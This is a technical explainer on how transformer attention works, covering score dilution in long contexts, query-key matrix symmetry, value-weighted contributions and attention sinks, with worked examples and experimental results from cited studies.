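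In practice, competing keys don't all have the same score. *Shortcut Before Circuit* defends the assumption that they do as a description of a head that has not yet learned which positions to suppress. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a bound that doesn't need this assumption. If m other keys score no more than Δ below the target, the target's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m exp(−Δ)). If a fixed share of the keys meets this condition as the text grows, the target's weight tends to zero.

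Under QK-norm with d_k = 64 and all gains equal to 1, a key that perfectly matches the query gets a score of 8. If all other keys are at right angles to the query, their scores are 0, and the matching key gets at least half the attention only if there are no more than about 2,980 other keys. Maintaining that share in a longer text requires larger gains, or other keys that point away from the query.

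Bansal and colleagues looked for this effect, which they call score dilution, in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They planted a one-line bug in a code repository and showed the models the bug with 5 to 10,000 lines of surrounding code. Accuracy fell sharply as the code got longer. Dilution would explain this, but another possible explanation is that longer programs contain more lines that might look like bugs.

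*LongGuard* (2026) measured attention in six models that screen text for unsafe content. As the researchers added harmless text around an unsafe passage, the passage's share of attention fell. When they repeated the unsafe passage instead, its share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at about 250. This suggests that competition from other content caused the drop, rather than length itself. The measurements are averages over all heads, so they can't show what happened in any particular head.

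A natural remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. If the factor is c ln n, a lead of L becomes cL ln n, and since exp(−cL ln n) = n^(−cL), the weight becomes about

a ≈ 1 / (1 + n^(1 − cL))

For large n this is close to 1 if cL is above 1 and close to 0 if cL is below 1. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that the logarithm is also the critical rate in a simplified model of attention. Slower growth makes all tokens collapse towards a single direction, while faster growth makes each position attend only to itself.

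The best test of the remedy leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained 345-million-parameter models on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones. They used entropy to measure how widely the heads spread their attention. A head that attends equally to m positions has an entropy of ln m. In a model with ordinary full attention, average entropy rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 positions to one over nearly 1,200.

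They then multiplied each query beyond the training length by 1 + 0.1 ln(p / 8192), where p is its position. At 64,000 tokens the factor is about 1.2. For a key that leads by 10, this is enough to multiply its weight relative to the others by eight, the same factor by which the text has grown. The rise in entropy halved, and the results on three retrieval tasks at 64,000 tokens changed as follows:

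| Task | Accuracy without scaling | Accuracy with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Find one planted fact | 1% | 100% |
| Find one among several similar facts | 0% | 83% |
| Follow a chain of variable assignments | 0% | 21% |

The model could evidently still match the query to the right key, but the weight was low because there were so many other keys. This model already normalised its queries, so QK-norm had not prevented the dilution. The third task had only 54% accuracy at the training length, and scaling recovered less than half of that accuracy.

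*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) compared two ways of scaling attention scores in models that mix attention with running summaries of the text. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped on longer texts, but multiplying them by a factor that grew with the logarithm of the token's position helped more.

Another approach, sparse attention, limits the number of keys. A separate step selects some positions or blocks of text, and the head mostly attends to those. Hu and colleagues found that this can keep entropy stable without preserving accuracy. In one sparse design, entropy changed by only 0.2 between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, but accuracy on the single planted fact fell from 89% to 25%. The selection step was failing, as it ranked the block containing the fact first in at least one layer in 29% of cases at 8,000 tokens and 6% at 32,000.

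### What recent models use

QK-norm is common in current open models. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) takes its version from Google's Gemma 3. Raschka's catalogue of open models, *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists some form of it in at least ten entries dated September to November 2026. They include StepFun's Step-5 Preview, Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, all named in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026). Muse Spark Open uses QK-norm without learned gains. Raschka notes that Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab, also normalises queries and keys.

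QK-Clip is rarer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using it, again to control growth under Muon. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) names Meta's Llama 4 among the models that scale scores with the logarithm of length, and Chen and colleagues name Qwen. These methods address different problems, so a model can combine them. For example, one 501-billion-parameter model in Raschka's catalogue has both QK-norm and query scaling. The catalogue doesn't record whether models divide by d_k or its square root, so it can't show how common the 1/d_k rule is.

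Kimi's developers have since moved towards limiting how positions compete for attention weight. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, use a form of linear attention, which replaces the table of weights with a running summary. In the other 24, each query attends to at most 2,048 selected positions, and any position outside the selection gets a weight of exactly zero, whatever its score would have been.

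### Reading a weight as a relative quantity

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a weight doesn't measure how well a key matches in absolute terms. The weights in a row add up to one even if every key is a poor match. In a model without rotary encoding or QK-norm, adding the same vector to every key would not change any weight, because it shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount.

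A weight also depends on keys at other positions. O'Desky writes out the full derivative of the softmax, in which raising the score of key k changes the weight of key j at a rate of −a_j a_k. In the worked example, removing position 1 would raise position 2's weight from 0.245 to 0.731, even though position 2's key and the query stay the same. A low weight may therefore reflect strong competition rather than a poor match. This dependence also makes it harder to trace a weight to features, because a feature can raise one position's weight by lowering another's score.

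Ratios between attention weights are easier to compare across texts than the weights themselves. A key whose score is 4 higher than every competitor's gets about 55 times the weight of each in a text of any length, but its own weight might be 0.35 in a short text and 0.0054 in a long one. It also helps to compare a weight with 1/n, the weight each of n keys would get if all scores were equal. Among 10,001 keys, a weight of 0.0054 is about 54 times that baseline, but it would be almost invisible on a heat map that colours cells by raw weight.

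In a model with a causal mask, the number of positions that share the weight also varies within a single attention pattern. The first position can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1. If a text has 1,000 tokens and all scores are equal, position i gives a weight of 1/i to each position it can attend to. Summed over the whole pattern, the first token receives about 7.5, the 500th about 0.7 and the last 0.001. Ranking tokens by the total attention they receive would put the first token far ahead, only because more positions can attend to it and the early rows divide their weight among fewer tokens.

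## Why attention from one token to another is not mutual

If "bank" attends strongly to "river", "river" may not attend to "bank". A head uses different matrices for queries and keys, so the two scores can differ. Even when the scores are equal, softmax usually turns them into different weights. In a model with a causal mask, one of the two weights is always zero.

### From scores to weights to the mask

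Suppose a head has d_k = 1 and reads hidden states with two entries. Its queries use only the first entry and its keys only the second, so

W_QK = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

Suppose token a has the hidden state (1, 0), query 1 and key 0, and token b has the hidden state (0, 1), query 0 and key 1. A token's score for another is its own query times the other's key, so a's score for b is 1, but b's score for a is 0. Each token's score for itself is also 0.

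Without a mask, token a has an attention weight of 0.731 on token b and 0.269 on itself. Both of token b's scores are 0, so its attention weights on token a and on itself are both 0.5.

The effect of softmax is easier to see when the scores are symmetric. Mehta (2025), in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, uses an invented table of how often words occur together, in which "river" and "bank" score 4, "river" and "flooded" 5, "bank" and "flooded" 3, and each word scores 0 with itself. Mehta divides each score by the total of its row, so "river" gives "bank" 0.44 of its attention and "bank" gives "river" 0.57. The weights differ because "river" has a stronger alternative in "flooded". With softmax the gap is wider, and a causal mask on the text "river bank flooded" then removes one direction completely:

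| | "river" to "bank" | "bank" to "river" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Softmax weight, no mask | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Softmax weight, causal mask | 0 | 0.98 |

BERT has no causal mask, so the two weights between a pair of tokens differ only because of the query and key matrices and softmax. In a model with the mask, an asymmetric query-key matrix matters when the order of the tokens changes. In the small head above, token a gives token b 73% of its attention when the text is "b a". When the text is "a b", token b gives 50% to token a and 50% to itself.

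### The symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Any square matrix W is the sum of a symmetric part S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part T = (W − Wᵀ)/2. For the small head these are

S = [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]]

T = [[0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0]]

S contributes 0.5 to both scores. T adds 0.5 to a's score for b and subtracts 0.5 from b's score for a, so a's score for b is 1 and b's score for a is 0. In general, S contributes the average of the two scores, and T contributes half their difference, with opposite signs in the two directions. T adds nothing to a token's score for itself.

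A token's score for itself therefore depends only on S, and the eigenvalues of S show which hidden states make that score positive. Here S has the eigenvalue 0.5 in the direction (1, 1) and −0.5 in the direction (1, −1), so a token with the hidden state (1, 1) has a score of 1 for itself, and a token with (1, −1) has a score of −1. Tokens attend more to tokens with similar hidden states along directions with positive eigenvalues, and more to tokens with opposite hidden states along directions with negative eigenvalues.

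O'Desky proves that S almost always has as many positive as negative eigenvalues. If a head's queries and keys together read 2d_k linearly independent directions of the hidden state, S has exactly d_k positive eigenvalues, d_k negative ones, and zeros for the rest. The small head has d_k = 1 and so has one of each. The reason is visible in a token's score for itself, which is proportional to the sum of the products q_r k_r over the entries of its query and key. Each product is a difference of two squares:

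q_r k_r = ((q_r + k_r)² − (q_r − k_r)²) / 4

Every entry therefore contributes one positive and one negative square.

The equal counts of positive and negative eigenvalues follow from the algebra, so they are not evidence of what a head has learned. O'Desky applies this to a "self-suppressing" head in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Migliarini had earlier found that 33 of the head's 64 largest eigenvalues were negative, and had suggested that negative eigenvalues caused the suppression. But the head has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, as does every other head in GPT-2.

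The sizes of the eigenvalues can still differ between heads. If the small head's keys used the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 1), the eigenvalues would be 0.9 and −0.1. They would still have opposite signs, but the attraction between similar tokens would be much stronger than the repulsion.

### What trained heads look like

O'Desky examined all 9,512 heads in fourteen models trained to predict the next token, the largest with 24 billion parameters. Every head had equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. The positive eigenvalues outweighed the negative ones in 57% of heads, the negative outweighed the positive in 14%, and the two were nearly balanced in the rest. The positive eigenvalues outweighed the negative ones in 79% of heads in one small model but in only 19% in another.

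One measure of a head's symmetry is the sum of the squared entries of S divided by the same sum for the whole matrix. This share is 0.5 for the small head and 0.82 for the version with keys along (0.8, 0.6). For random query and key matrices, the expected share is barely above one half (0.5007 for hidden states with 768 entries). Between 76% and 99% of the heads in each model were above this baseline.

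A lean towards symmetry is common, but those percentages don't measure how strong it is. Some heads were almost entirely symmetric, but a head with a share of 0.51 counts the same as one with a share of 0.95. For models with rotary encoding, the measurement also uses only the matrix for distance zero.

The symmetric share can also include parts of the matrix that only shift all the scores in a row equally, which has no effect on attention. The share therefore describes only the matrix, and one would have to run the head on text to see how unequal its scores are in practice.

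### How the training task affects symmetry

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, argue that filling in blanks pushes the query-key matrix towards symmetry, while predicting the next token makes it directional. Their derivation starts from how one pair of positions changes the matrix in training. When position i attends to position j, the update to W_QK is proportional to

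β_ij h_iᵀ h_j

where β_ij is a number that depends on how more attention from i to j would affect the prediction error. For the tokens a and b above, aᵀb is [[0, 1], [0, 0]], the matrix of the small head. One can think of that head as the result of training a to attend to b and never the reverse.

In a model without a causal mask, b can also attend to a, which adds a multiple of bᵀa = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. If the two multiples are equal, the sum is symmetric. Saponati and colleagues assume that they are roughly equal, because when one word helps to predict another, the second often helps to predict the first. With a causal mask, only the later token can attend to the earlier one, so each pair contributes only one of the two updates.

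This argument is simplified in that it leaves out softmax and treats W_QK as if training changed it directly rather than through W_Q and W_K. In BERT-style training, the model also predicts only the blanked-out tokens, usually 15% to 30% of the text, so most updates have no matching update in the other direction. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric.

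The paper uses "directional" in a more specific sense than "asymmetric". Column k of W_QK multiplies entry k of the hidden state at the key position. If a few columns are much longer than the others, a few entries of that hidden state have a large effect on how much attention the position receives. The paper's directionality score compares unusually long rows with unusually long columns. It is −1 if only columns stand out and 1 if only rows do. The small head is in one sense as asymmetric as its size allows, since one of its two scores is zero. But it isn't directional, because its longest row and longest column have the same length.

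The explanation for long columns is that a token lengthens columns when other positions use it as context, and rows when the model is predicting it. In a text of N tokens, the token at position k is context for N − k later tokens and has k − 1 earlier ones as its own context. Words that tend to come early should therefore lengthen columns more than rows. However, the proof assumes that most tokens in the vocabulary tend to come early. If tokens were equally likely at every position, the two effects would balance.

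The measurements are better evidence than the proof. Saponati and colleagues computed both scores for dozens of published models and took the median over each model's layers. A symmetry score of zero means no lean either way. (Their formula gives a fully symmetric matrix a score of 2, although the paper gives the maximum as 1, so it is safer to compare these scores with one another than to convert them to O'Desky's measure.)

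| Model | Training task | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | fill in blanks | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | fill in blanks | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | fill in blanks | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | fill in blanks | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

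The difference in symmetry is clear, though ModernBERT is hardly more symmetric than GPT-2. The difference in directionality is less reliable. BERT-tiny has the most extreme directionality score in the full list despite having no causal mask, and Llama 3 8B appears twice, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

Published models differ in many ways besides their training task, so Saponati and colleagues also trained the same 12-layer architecture on both tasks. On all three datasets, the version trained to fill in blanks became more symmetric and the version trained to predict the next token became more directional. The gap in directionality was smaller on two of the datasets. These results make it much more likely that the training task causes the difference.

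This is compatible with O'Desky's finding that heads in next-token models lean towards symmetry, because O'Desky compares these heads with random matrices, while Saponati and colleagues compare next-token models with models that fill in blanks. GPT-2's symmetry score of 0.15 fits both findings, since it is above zero and well below BERT's 0.51. A mild lean towards symmetry is also compatible with long columns, which can come from a small part of the matrix. O'Desky notes that the theorem about filling in blanks doesn't apply to next-token models and calls their lean towards symmetry unexplained.

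The two papers also measure different objects. Saponati and colleagues add up the query-key matrices of all heads in a layer, and the sum can be symmetric even when the heads are not. If one head has the matrix [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and another has [[0, 0], [1, 0]], each attends in only one direction, but their sum is symmetric. A high symmetry score for a layer therefore doesn't show that any of its heads attends mutually.

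If training a model to fill in blanks leads to symmetric matrices, starting with symmetric ones might speed up training. Saponati and colleagues tested this by setting W_K equal to W_Q at the start and then letting the two change freely. On Wikipedia text, a 4-layer model reached the ordinary model's final error in 73% fewer passes through the data, and a 12-layer model in 20% fewer. On web text, the reductions were 69% and 35%. On a small set of online comments, they were 26% and zero, and the 12-layer model ended slightly worse than the ordinary one. The matrices became less symmetric during training but stayed more symmetric than those that started out random.

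The benefit was smaller in the larger model, so it may not carry over to models of practical size. It also may not come from symmetry. With W_K equal to W_Q, every token starts with a positive score for itself and for tokens like it, which could be useful regardless of symmetry.

### Sharing one matrix between queries and keys

Keeping W_K equal to W_Q permanently would halve the number of query-key parameters. SS (2026), in *Your Query Is My Key*, sets out what a head would lose. Each position would have one vector z in place of a query and a key, and the score would be

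s_ij = z_i · z_j / √d_k

If each token's query and key were the same vector, i's score for j would always equal j's score for i, because the order of vectors in a dot product doesn't matter. A token's score for itself would be its squared length divided by √d_k, which can't be negative. This would rule out the small head above and any other head in which tokens give low scores to similar tokens. This case is the exception to O'Desky's theorem, because the queries and keys use the same d_k directions and S therefore has no negative eigenvalues.

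Sharing the matrix also means that the position with the longest z has at least as high a score with itself as with any other position, because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the square of the longer one's length. Rotary encoding doesn't remove these limits, because it only rotates the vectors before the dot product. It does let the score depend on which of two words comes first, so a causal model with a shared matrix could still treat "a b" and "b a" differently.

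SS cites Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026), who found that sharing a matrix between keys and values preserved quality, whereas sharing one between queries and keys lost the direction of attention. To keep the direction and still save the parameters, SS arranges the heads in a ring. Each head has one matrix for its queries and uses the next head's matrix for its keys. The query-key matrix of head h is then W_h W_(h+1)ᵀ, which is generally not symmetric. With only two heads, the two query-key matrices are transposes of each other, so if one head makes a attend to b, the other makes b attend to a.

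The ring has a drawback in training, because each matrix has to produce one head's queries and another head's keys. Suppose the task requires queries in a direction u to match keys in a direction v. Early in training, every matrix in the ring contains both directions, so each head matches u with v but also u with u, v with v and v with u. If the four matches are equally strong, three quarters of the query-key matrix's squared size is unwanted. Separate query and key matrices can avoid the unwanted matches from the start.

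SS compared the two designs in small models, mostly with two layers. Both were about 90% accurate on news classification, and their accuracy on image classification differed by less than half a percentage point. The clearest differences were on a recall task, in which the model reads a list of pairs and must return the partner of a given item. With 8 pairs and 4 heads, ordinary attention reached 96.0% and the ring 95.6%. With 16 heads and longer training, ordinary attention reached 97.2% and the ring only 8.3%.

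With 32 heads, ordinary attention did better on lists of 8 pairs (94.6% against 37.9%), but the ring did better on lists of 10 (63.9% against 5.4%). Each figure is an average of three runs, which differed widely in some settings. The results show that heads can share matrices and still attend directionally, but not that the ring can reliably replace ordinary attention in larger models.

### Why a score is not a similarity

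The common description of attention as a measure of how similar two tokens are is close to true only when queries and keys share a matrix. In the small head, a and b are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, yet a's score for b is 1 and its score for itself is 0.

A symmetric query-key matrix doesn't make the score a measure of similarity either. With S alone, the hidden state (1, −1) would score −1 with itself and 1 with its opposite. The score measures how well one token's key fits another token's query, and training can make that fit depend on similarity, contrast or a grammatical relation. Trained models contain heads that detect matching statements and heads that detect clashing ones, and one head attends to whatever doesn't belong.

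### Why a column is not a row

In an attention pattern, the row for "river" lists the weights that "river" gives to each token, and softmax makes these add up to 1. The column for "river" lists the weights it receives from each token, which need not add up to 1. In Mehta's example, with softmax and no mask, the columns add up to 1.60 for "river", 0.40 for "bank" and 1.00 for "flooded".

The weights within a column also come from different rows, each divided by its own total. In the small head, the column for a contains 0.27 from a and 0.5 from b, although both scores are 0. The weight from a is lower only because a also matches b strongly. Comparing two weights in a column therefore doesn't show which token matches the key better.

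Scores can't be compared directly between rows either, because all the scores in one row may be higher than those in another without any effect on the weights. Instead, we can compare how far the key's score in each row is above or below the score of another key that both positions can attend to. In the row for "bank", for example, "river" scores 4 and "flooded" scores 3. The difference is 1, so "river" gets 2.72 times the weight of "flooded".

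## Why a heavily attended token may contribute little

When a head attends from position i to position j, the attention weight multiplies a vector, and that vector can be short. It is the transformed value of position j, which is h_j W_OV, or equivalently v_j W_O. The contribution of position j is the weight times the transformed value:

c_ij = a_ij h_j W_OV

The head's output at position i is the sum, over all key positions, of each transformed value vector multiplied by its attention weight. A large weight on a short vector can therefore add less to the output than a small weight on a long one.

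### Weight times transformed value

In the earlier example with three keys, suppose that W_O is the identity matrix, so that the transformed values are the values themselves. The contributions are then:

| Key position | Weight | Length of value | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.1 | (0.067, 0) | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 2 | (0, 0.490) | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 1 | (0.090, 0) | 0.090 |

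Position 1 has more than seven times the weight of position 3 but contributes a shorter vector. Position 2 supplies most of the output.

The length of v_j alone is not a safe measure, because doubling W_V and halving W_O doubles it but leaves every contribution the same.

### The separator token in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured contributions in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. Each passage had a special start token, then two paragraphs with a separator token after each. Clark and colleagues (2019) had reported that BERT's heads often give the separator a very large share of their attention, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the other tokens contain nothing useful to it.

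The rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the transformed value vector was −0.69 for separators, so large weights tended to go with short vectors. The correlation was weaker for the start token (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25), and close to zero for all other tokens (−0.06). Special tokens and punctuation dominated the attention weights in many layers, but they mattered much less than ordinary words when judged by the length of their contributions.

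The correlation of −0.69 is calculated from about 35 million weights across all 144 heads. Within one head, a token's transformed value is the same for every query position, so it doesn't get shorter when the token receives more attention. The correlation mainly reflects differences between heads, because heads that attend heavily to separators tend to have short transformed values for them.

BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through their values. Across the vocabulary, rarer words had longer transformed values (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Kobayashi and colleagues also compared contributions with attention weights in a German-to-English translation model, using human annotations of which words correspond. Contributions gave more accurate word alignments.

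### What length leaves out

The length of a position's contribution is a better guide than its attention weight, but contributions are vectors and can cancel. Suppose the value at position 1 in the example were (0, −0.737) instead of (0.1, 0). Its contribution would be (0, −0.49), the opposite of position 2's. These would be by far the two longest contributions, but they would cancel, leaving only position 3's contribution, (0.09, 0), as the head's output. Both positions would still matter, since setting position 2's contribution to zero would change the output to (0.09, −0.49). Contributions from different heads can cancel in the same way.

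Part of a contribution's length may also be unrelated to where the head attends. BERT adds a learned constant vector b to every value, so every transformed value contains b W_O. Since the attention weights sum to one, these terms add up to exactly b W_O in the output, whatever the attention pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues include this constant in each transformed value.

A contribution's direction matters too, because later parts of the model respond to some directions much more than to others. For example, a later head's queries depend on at most d_k directions of the hidden state. A contribution at right angles to all of them can't change where that head attends from this position, however long it is. Finding out whether a contribution affects a particular prediction requires knowing which directions the prediction depends on, or changing the contribution and rerunning the model.

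### The discovery of attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever its content. The name comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who wanted language models to handle endless text in limited memory. An obvious method is to store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. They found that predictions collapsed as soon as the first tokens of the text dropped out of the store. Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave these results on a book of 65,000 tokens:

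| Stored tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first tokens with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping the original words, so the model did not depend on what those tokens meant. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, heads in all but the bottom two layers attended heavily to the first token. Removing it degraded some models much less. In a separate test, Falcon 7B had a perplexity of 12.1 with the first token and 17.9 without it.

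Removing a token that contributes little can still do a lot of damage because its key affects the weights of all the other tokens. If an attention sink has a weight of 0.8, deleting it makes every other weight five times as large, so tokens that had little effect on the head's output now contribute five times as much. A small contribution therefore doesn't show that the model would work without the token.

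*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the sink in a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. The causal mask explains very little of this, because if all scores were equal, the first token of a 1,000-token text would receive about 0.75% on average.

Sinks also occur beyond the first token and outside language models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, list separators in BERT, punctuation in some language models and patches of plain background in image models. They stress that a sink must carry little information relevant to the task as well as receive a large weight.

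Leaving the sink out of a heat map and rescaling the other weights makes the remaining tokens look more important than they are. If the sink has 0.95 of the attention and some word has 0.03, rescaling raises the word to 0.6. The word then appears to dominate the head's output, although its contribution is as small as before.

### How a sink gets a large weight and a short value

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined the vectors behind the sink in Llama 3 8B. From an early layer onwards, the first token's hidden state is far longer than the others, with extremely large numbers in a few entries, yet its keys and values are shorter than average. The key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so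 for the same query, a key of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 scores higher than a key of length 4 with a cosine of 0.1.

The first position suits this role in a causal model because every later position can attend to it. Gu and colleagues counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, this was true of 99% of heads on ordinary text, 91% on random tokens, and none on text that repeated one token. With rotary encoding, every position in the repeated text has the same hidden state, so the first one no longer stands out.

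The sink forms differently in different models. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how it forms in the smallest GPT-2, which adds the same learned vector to every query. A key that points along this learned vector gets a higher score from every position. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the first position's vector into one with a few very large entries, and the key matrices convert the result into keys that point along the learned vector.

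They tested each step by changing it. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention in the middle and upper layers. Setting the query constant to zero reduced this to 25%, and giving the first position the second position's vector reduced it to 2%. Erasing the first token's own vector left it at 56%, so in GPT-2 the position creates the sink, whatever word is there. Many other models have sinks without a query constant, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces all sinks.

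### A head with nothing to read

The most common explanation of why models learn sinks is that they let a head output almost nothing when it has nothing relevant to attend to. A head that responds to something specific, such as an earlier apostrophe, has no match at most positions, but its attention weights must still sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of the value vectors, so it will not be close to zero unless the weight falls on a short vector, such as a sink's.

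In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found this arrangement in the Gemma 7B head described earlier, which attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start of the text. In their example, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters to test whether the sum-to-one rule is responsible. One version replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Another used the sigmoid but divided each result by the total, so the weights again summed to one.

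| Attention weights | Heads with a sink on the first token | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, not divided | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid versions differ only in whether they normalise the attention weights, so the difference in their results is strong evidence that normalisation causes the sink. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with unnormalised sigmoids reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the error slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

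A second experiment tested the role of the short value. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key, which training could adjust, and an extra value that training could not change. When the extra value was zero, the sink moved from the first token to the extra key. As they made the extra value longer, the sink moved back:

| Length of the extra value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
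|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | 4% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 26% |

The prediction error hardly changed. Most of the idle weight evidently goes to whichever position adds least to the output, which a reader of raw attention weights would not expect.

The training task also affects how much attention the first token receives. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models with about a million parameters to retrieve a planted item from a sequence. The first token received 31.6% of the attention when training scored the model's predictions at every position, compared with 4.9% when it scored only the final answer. What a head writes at an unscored position affects the training loss much less, so there is less pressure to keep it close to zero. The effect was large but uneven, with 46%,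 9% and 41% in three runs that scored every position. The models also retrieved the right item only about a third of the time, while choosing a planted item at random would succeed a quarter of the time.

### A task that softmax can't solve without a sink

These experiments show what training tends to produce, while *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one task, any accurate model of a certain kind must have a sink. Each sequence has a start token followed by other tokens, one of which is a trigger at a random position. Three entries of each token's vector mark it as start, trigger or ordinary. At least two more entries hold random content, except in the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens up to that point, excluding the start token, and everywhere else it must output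 the zero vector.

The main theorem concerns a single attention layer with one head. For any small ε and δ, there is a threshold for the model's worst-case error over all sequences. Every such model with error below that threshold gives the start token a weight of at least 1 − ε at all positions except the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ.

A sequence of three tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the start, an ordinary token z and the trigger.

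1. Position 1 can attend only to itself and must output zero, so the start token's transformed value must be close to zero.
2. Position 2 must also output zero. The start token adds almost nothing, so the weight on z times the transformed value of z must be close to zero.
3. If the transformed value were close to zero for many different z, the output at the trigger could not follow z. It could vary only along one direction, that of the trigger's own transformed value. But the correct output is an average that includes z.
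4. The weight on z at position 2 must therefore be close to zero, which leaves nearly all the weight on the start token.

ReLU attention avoids this because all its weights can be zero at once. It replaces each negative score with zero and divides by the number of positions so far, not counting the start token. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU model that solves the task exactly and gives the start token no weight at any ordinary position. In line with the theorems, small trained models gave the start token nearly all their attention under softmax and almost none under ReLU.

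The theorem leaves out feed-forward networks and the addition of each layer's output to the hidden state. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. It also assumes a single head, which matters because two heads could cancel each other's output. Suppose both attend evenly to all tokens except the start, and one writes the average while the other writes its negative. The layer then outputs zero at every ordinary position without a sink. If the second head attends to the start token only at the trigger, the first head's average remains there. This solution seems hard to reach through training. Ran-Milo trained a two-layer model with two heads per layer, and all four heads developed sinks.

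The result shows that softmax can make a sink necessary, but evidence from large language models is needed to determine whether their sinks exist for this reason. The apostrophe head is the clearest known case that resembles the task.

### Do sinks limit mixing?

Barbero and colleagues argue that, more broadly, sinks help keep the hidden states at different positions distinct. Attention averages information across positions, and repeating this over many layers can make those states too similar. A head that attends to a sink slows this process because it leaves the hidden state almost unchanged.

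Their argument uses a bound on how much a change to one token can affect the final hidden state at another. The change can travel along many paths through the layers, and the bound multiplies the attention weights along each path. If sinks reduce the weights on ordinary tokens from 0.1 to 0.02, the product for a path with three such steps falls from 0.001 to 0.000008. (The bound treats the weights as fixed, although a change to a token would also alter them.)

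Researchers replaced a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the start token, and attention patterns also became smoother. This fits the account that attention to the start token limits mixing between tokens, but the model was not trained on input without a start token. In a small model that always had a start token in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, so the removal disrupts much more than mixing.

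The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The evidence is stronger for text length than for size. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on the same number of tokens but with texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and common with long ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, they found that the share of heads giving the start token more than 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues, using a lower threshold of 30%, found a clear increase with size in only one of the five model families they compared.

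The explanation that sinks limit mixing is compatible with the explanation that inactive heads have nothing to read. Attention weights must sum to one, so an inactive head needs a sink, and limiting mixing is a reason a deep model might benefit from having so many inactive heads. Longer texts could also produce more sinks simply because a head's trigger is absent from more positions, so the training experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

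### Can a sink carry information about the text?

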